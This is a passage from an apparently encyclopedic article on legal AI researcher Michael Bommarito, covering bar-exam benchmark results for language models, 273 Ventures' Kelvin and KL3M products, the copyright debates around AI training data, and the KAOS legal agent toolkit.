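These scores are all from models that are now several generations old. By 2026, bar questions had become a routine check on new models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training for large models, includes 608 of them among its tests. In another of its tests, models judge whether a cited passage supports or contradicts a judicial opinion. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on that test, compared with about 0.3 for guessing.

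Some newer tests also grade the reasoning behind each answer. The legal research company Descrybe tested its own product, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 bar questions, and checked whether each system had found the right rule and applied it properly. Descrybe's product scored highest, according to LawSites' *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026). The company had just put the product on sale, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

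Results from other countries suggest that written answers remained harder than multiple choice. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the top human candidates on four Indian multiple-choice law exams. On written papers for advocates at India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave it a lower total than they gave the human candidate. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the threshold for admission to the bar in Taiwan, and that three of them, including GPT-5.2, approached the average score of successful candidates.

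Law professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's models on the same curve as their students. In 2025, o3 received grades from A+ to B. In 2026, GPT-5.5 received two A+ grades and nothing below a B+, though by some measures it did slightly worse than o3. The professors called GPT-5.5's results good but "far short of superhuman" (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, TaxProf Blog, 2026). The lack of clear improvement is weak evidence that models' legal ability has stopped growing, because a model near the top of the curve has little room to improve.

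Language models have much more room to improve on full legal assignments. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released a test with more than 1,200 tasks modeled on law firm work. A task counts as complete only if the result meets every criterion that experts set for it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 7.1 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 2.1 percent, according to Blockchain.News' *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results* (2026).

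Those figures don't mean 93 percent of the work was wrong. The test has about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task. If a model met each one 96 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would still meet all of them in fewer than one task in ten. A strict standard makes sense for work that goes to a client unchecked, but a lawyer who reviews a draft can use it even if it has two or three faults. The results cover only models available in spring 2026.

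The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination is replacing the exam that GPT-4 passed. Ten jurisdictions used the new exam in July 2026, and the rest of the rollout will take about two years, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners (2026).

### Bommarito's view of the results

In 2023 Bommarito discussed the exam tests on the legal technology podcast The Geek in Review. He understood the excitement in the press, but said that most experts who followed the technology had expected the results and had already moved on to how lawyers would use it. Only months earlier, however, he and Katz had written that GPT-3.5 had surprised them.

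His main concern was legal education. He warned that law schools would do their students a disservice for many years if they did not immediately start teaching first- and second-year students to use language models properly. Days after the recording, news broke that a New York lawyer had filed a brief written with ChatGPT without understanding that such tools can invent cases. The accounting paper had documented the same kind of error that January.

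Bommarito also expected the next 12 to 36 months to be pivotal for the billable hour, the practice of charging clients for lawyers' time. That period ended in mid-2026. He thought AI could reduce the cost of legal work, but only after firms dealt with decades of inefficiency and poorly matched data.

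## 273 Ventures, the Kelvin data products and present role

Bommarito and Katz started another company, 273 Ventures, with Jillian Bommarito and Jessica Melford Katz in 2022, four years after the sale of LexPredict. According to Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*, Michael Bommarito was chief executive, and Melford Katz, who has a doctorate in analytic philosophy, was vice president of training. Jillian Bommarito was chief risk officer. Daniel Katz was CSO, which Ambrogi (2024), in *All About KL3M, the First LLM Built from Scratch for Legal*, gives as chief science officer and VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024) gives as chief strategy officer. Ambrogi also counts all four as founders of LexPredict.

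### The Kelvin Legal Data OS

273 Ventures sells or releases its data and software under the brand Kelvin. The Kelvin Legal Data OS organizes a law firm's existing records. It connects documents, court dockets and other data in separate systems, uses character recognition to turn scanned pages into text, and includes legal dictionaries. The firm can then send the text through a common interface to a language model such as GPT-4 or to one on its own machines. Users need to know Python, command-line tools or web programming interfaces, according to Legaltech Hub's *Kelvin Legal Data OS by 273Ventures*, so the product suits firms with technical staff.

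One use is checking bills before they go out. Corporate clients often give their law firms guidelines on what they will pay for. According to Legaltech Hub's *AI Billing Compliance by 273Ventures*, the software extracts the rules from those guidelines, gives each line of a draft bill a standard task code, and corrects lines that break a rule. For example, if a client refuses to pay for a second lawyer at a meeting, the software should catch the charge. Neither directory listing includes a success rate.

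### The DataPack and the first KL3M models

In August 2023 the company released the Kelvin Legal DataPack, a dataset of more than 150 billion tokens of legal, regulatory and financial text. Its sources included EDGAR, the database of company filings that LexPredict had also used, and PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. A separate part held nearly 20 billion tokens of contracts. Customers could use the text to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one.

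Kelvin's main selling point was legal safety. The comedian Sarah Silverman was suing OpenAI over the use of her book as training data, and Bommarito told Legal IT Insider that firms needed to know "the training data isn't going to bite them". Katz acknowledged that, with such narrow training data, Kelvin could not write a sonnet as GPT-4 could.

In late February 2024, 273 Ventures released two language models under the name KL3M, short for Kelvin Legal Large Language Model. They had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The smaller one could run on a MacBook Air. The company trained them on about 350 billion tokens of English text from the DataPack. That is more than twice the size it had announced for the DataPack the previous August, so the collection had probably grown. It advertised the models for drafting time entries, contract clauses, company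 filings and patents. Katz told VentureBeat that several law firms were already using KL3M but would not name them.

On March 20, 2024, the non-profit Fairly Trained announced that it had certified KL3M, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model*. KL3M was the first large language model it certified, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. To qualify, a developer must own its training data, license it for that purpose, or take it from the public domain or from works under a suitable open license, according to Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*. The developer applies, pays a fee and goes through a review. The certificate covers where the training data came from, not how well the model works.

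The evidence on the models' quality comes from the company. It mainly measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The larger KL3M model had lower perplexity than ten other models on legal text and wiki entries, and it produced less toxic text than small rivals such as Microsoft's Phi-2.

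A model trained on legal filings should be good at predicting more of them, so the result on wiki entries is more interesting. But the ten models used for comparison included GPT-2 Large, which was five years old. Perplexity also depends on how each model splits text into tokens, and a model can predict text well without giving correct legal answers.

### The KL3M Data Project

The founders later released a much larger collection for free through the non-profit ALEA Institute (the Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI). In April 2025, *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) described the collection, which contained more than 132 million documents. The release included a training-ready snapshot of 579.8 billion tokens and the software that built the collection.

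They put each source through three tests in order. A source that passes any one of them can go in.

1. **Was it free of copyright from the start?** Works by federal employees in their official roles are, and so are statutes and court decisions.
2. **Has it since entered the public domain?** The copyright may have expired, as with the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, or the owner may have given it up.
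3. **Does its license leave users free enough?** The license must allow commercial use and adapted versions, and must not forbid machine learning. Any duty to credit the source must be practical to meet.

A federal regulation on air pollution passes the first test because agency employees wrote it as part of their jobs, and federal law gives such works no copyright. The collection therefore includes the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, as about 262,000 documents averaging 523 tokens each.

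A Wikipedia article fails all three tests. Its volunteer authors still hold the copyright. Their license, CC BY-SA, allows commercial use but requires users to credit the authors and release adapted versions on the same terms, a condition called "share-alike". Bommarito and colleagues argued that a language model cannot credit the particular articles behind an answer, and that share-alike would force developers to release the whole model under Wikipedia's license.

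They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, how a developer could comply. The foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. They accepted that the foundation's reading is not definitive. Much depends on whether a trained model legally counts as an adapted version of the articles, which is disputed.

The project also records each document's provenance. For example, the first stage for the *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, a 168-page government manual from 1951, stores the original PDF with its source, its legal status and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change. The second stage extracts the text, and the third converts it to tokens. Each version links to the one before it, so a developer who finds a strange passage in the training data can trace it back to the scanned manual. The software flags poor-quality text, partly with the entropy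 measure that Bommarito and Katz had applied to the United States Code.

### What the collection contains

Bommarito and colleagues refer to 16 sources, but their tables list 15. The five largest by token count provide most of the text.

| Source | Documents (millions) | Estimated tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| EDGAR company filings | 74.1 | 975.3 |
| GovInfo federal publications | 15.3 | 87.2 |
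| US patents | 6.6 | 81.6 |
| RECAP archive of federal court records | 16.8 | 65.3 |
| EU Official Journal | 1.4 | 52.4 |
| Ten other sources | 18.2 | 86.6 |
| **Total** | **132.3** | **1,348.4** |

EDGAR filings account for 72 percent of the estimated tokens. Their legal basis is less simple than that of a federal regulation, because companies write the filings and can hold copyright in them. Bommarito and colleagues included them under the third test, reasoning that securities law and EDGAR's terms give the public sufficient rights. They may be right, but they gave only a line to an argument that most of the collection depends on.

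Court records raise a similar problem, because they can include briefs by private lawyers. Bommarito and colleagues relied partly on a public-domain dedication by the Free Law Project, which runs the RECAP archive, but the project can waive only the rights it holds. They also wrote that Britain's Open Government License would complicate training, yet they included British legislation released under it. They claimed only to reduce legal risk, and their collection is easier to defend than a copy of the open web.

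### The argument about fair use and contracts

Bommarito and colleagues argued that fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, is a poor foundation for an industry. A developer raises it as a defense after being sued, and the outcome depends on the facts of each case, so one developer's victory may not protect another. More than 40 countries have fair use or a similar rule, but the details vary.

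Their second argument is that a developer could win on copyright and still face a contract claim, because many websites' terms forbid automated copying, commercial use or AI training. The main legal question is whether federal copyright law overrides such claims. Most academics think it does, according to the paper, but a survey of 279 cases found that courts more often let the claims stand. Courts also disagree about when a website's terms bind its visitors.

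The authors objected on moral as well as legal grounds. They thought the most serious criticism of language models was that developers had taken the work of people whose jobs the models might replace. They preferred that developers get consent and pay for the work, and doubted that paying fairly would slow progress much, given how much money was already going into AI.

Courts have since ruled both for and against fair use. In June 2025, federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both decisions were limited to the evidence in each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), and the *Bartz* judge considered Anthropic's library of pirated books separately. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Mills' *AI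 Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

The next major ruling involved Ross Intelligence, a legal technology company that had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to court decisions. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued and won. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld that result in the first American appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court found that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and that Ross had meant its system to compete with Westlaw, as Brinsa explained in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

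Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Mills read it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens makers of generative AI. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

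Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the wider question was still open in early November 2026. Bommarito and colleagues had predicted that the uncertainty would last for years, and so far they have been right. The California rulings show that a fair use defense can succeed, but developers cannot count on it. The rulings concern copyright, so they do not resolve the argument about contracts.

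### The case for broader data

Strict rules reduce the range of text a model can learn from. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of this effect. For their rival dataset, *The Common Pile v0.1*, they collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They accepted share-alike licenses, so the dataset includes Wikipedia.

They trained models of the same design and size on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, then tested them on seven sets of questions about general knowledge and common sense. The model trained on their own data outscored the one trained on KL3M in all seven sets. It also outscored the one trained on the Pile, an older collection that includes copyrighted text, in five.

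The experiment has limits as a test of KL3M. None of the seven sets was specifically about law, and the rival team had adjusted its mix of sources after seeing how well trial models learned from each source. The experiment also tested KL3M's data, not the models 273 Ventures had built. Still, the result fits Katz's remark about the sonnet, and Bommarito and colleagues expected developers to combine their collection with other licensed text.

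FineWeb, a dataset of unlicensed web pages, did best on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that their own data lacked the blogs, hobby pages and tutorials that teach everyday common sense. But their larger models, trained on one and two trillion tokens, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training budget. Openly licensed text can therefore support a capable general model, at least by the standards of 2023, if developers accept the share-alike risk that Bommarito and colleagues refused.

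Both teams doubted a third dataset, Common Corpus, whose makers say it contains only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. Bommarito and colleagues wrote that even a quick look revealed a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material, but they did not say how much. Kandpal and colleagues reported that Common Corpus lacks complete license records for individual documents and draws on OpenAlex, a research index with known licensing errors.

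### KAOS

In 2026, 273 Ventures released KAOS, the Kelvin Agentic Operating System, a free set of software packages for building legal AI agents. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. In an example from the company's *kaos-agents*, the task is to review five confidentiality agreements for unusual terms.

KAOS first converts each Word file into a structured document of headings, paragraphs and tables. It can label each piece with its source file, page and position on the page, according to 273 Ventures' *kaos-content*. For scanned documents, it uses character recognition and can repeat the process if the first result is poor, according to Legaltech Hub's *KAOS by 273Ventures*.

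The program then splits the text into sentences. An inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks every sentence for relevance, which reduces the risk of missing a clause in an unexpected place. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the answer from the sentences that remain. Each finding links to its paragraph, and to its page if the file has page numbers. If no relevant sentences remain, the program returns a reason instead of an answer.

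In the company's example, this process caught a signature block that named DynaMo in an agreement with ExMachi Bank. Reviewing all five agreements cost about 18 cents.

A link to the right paragraph lets a reader check an answer quickly, but the answer may still be wrong about what the paragraph means. The company has published tests of consistency, which don't measure accuracy. It ran the same request several times and divided the number of findings that two runs shared by the number of distinct findings across the two. Haiku scored at least 0.95. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 to 0.79, so two lawyers asking the same question could get noticeably different results. Sonnet usually scored above 0.92 but fell as low as 0.62.

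The choice of models is in tension with the KL3M project. Bommarito and colleagues had criticized practically all existing language models for using copyrighted work without consent, yet the example uses models from Anthropic, the company that settled *Bartz*. KAOS records the provenance of a firm's documents, but not of the model's training data. Legaltech Hub lists KAOS as running entirely on the user's own systems, without sending documents or prompts to a vendor's cloud, but this is true only if the firm uses a local model. The example sends text to Anthropic.

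KAOS has a permissive license that lets firms keep their changes to the code private, whereas LexPredict had chosen a stricter license for ContraxSuite. In May 2026, 273 Ventures' *kaos-core* still labeled the central package as alpha, meaning an early version that may change. The company also warned in the agent package's documentation that one type of agent had no working limit on spending. In June 2026, 273 Ventures had only 52 followers on GitHub, although law firms can use the code without following the company.

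### Present role

In July 2026, Stanford Law School still listed Bommarito as chief executive of 273 Ventures. His 2025 research included a solo paper on software binaries, the compiled files that computers run, and another presenting OpenGloss, a dictionary.
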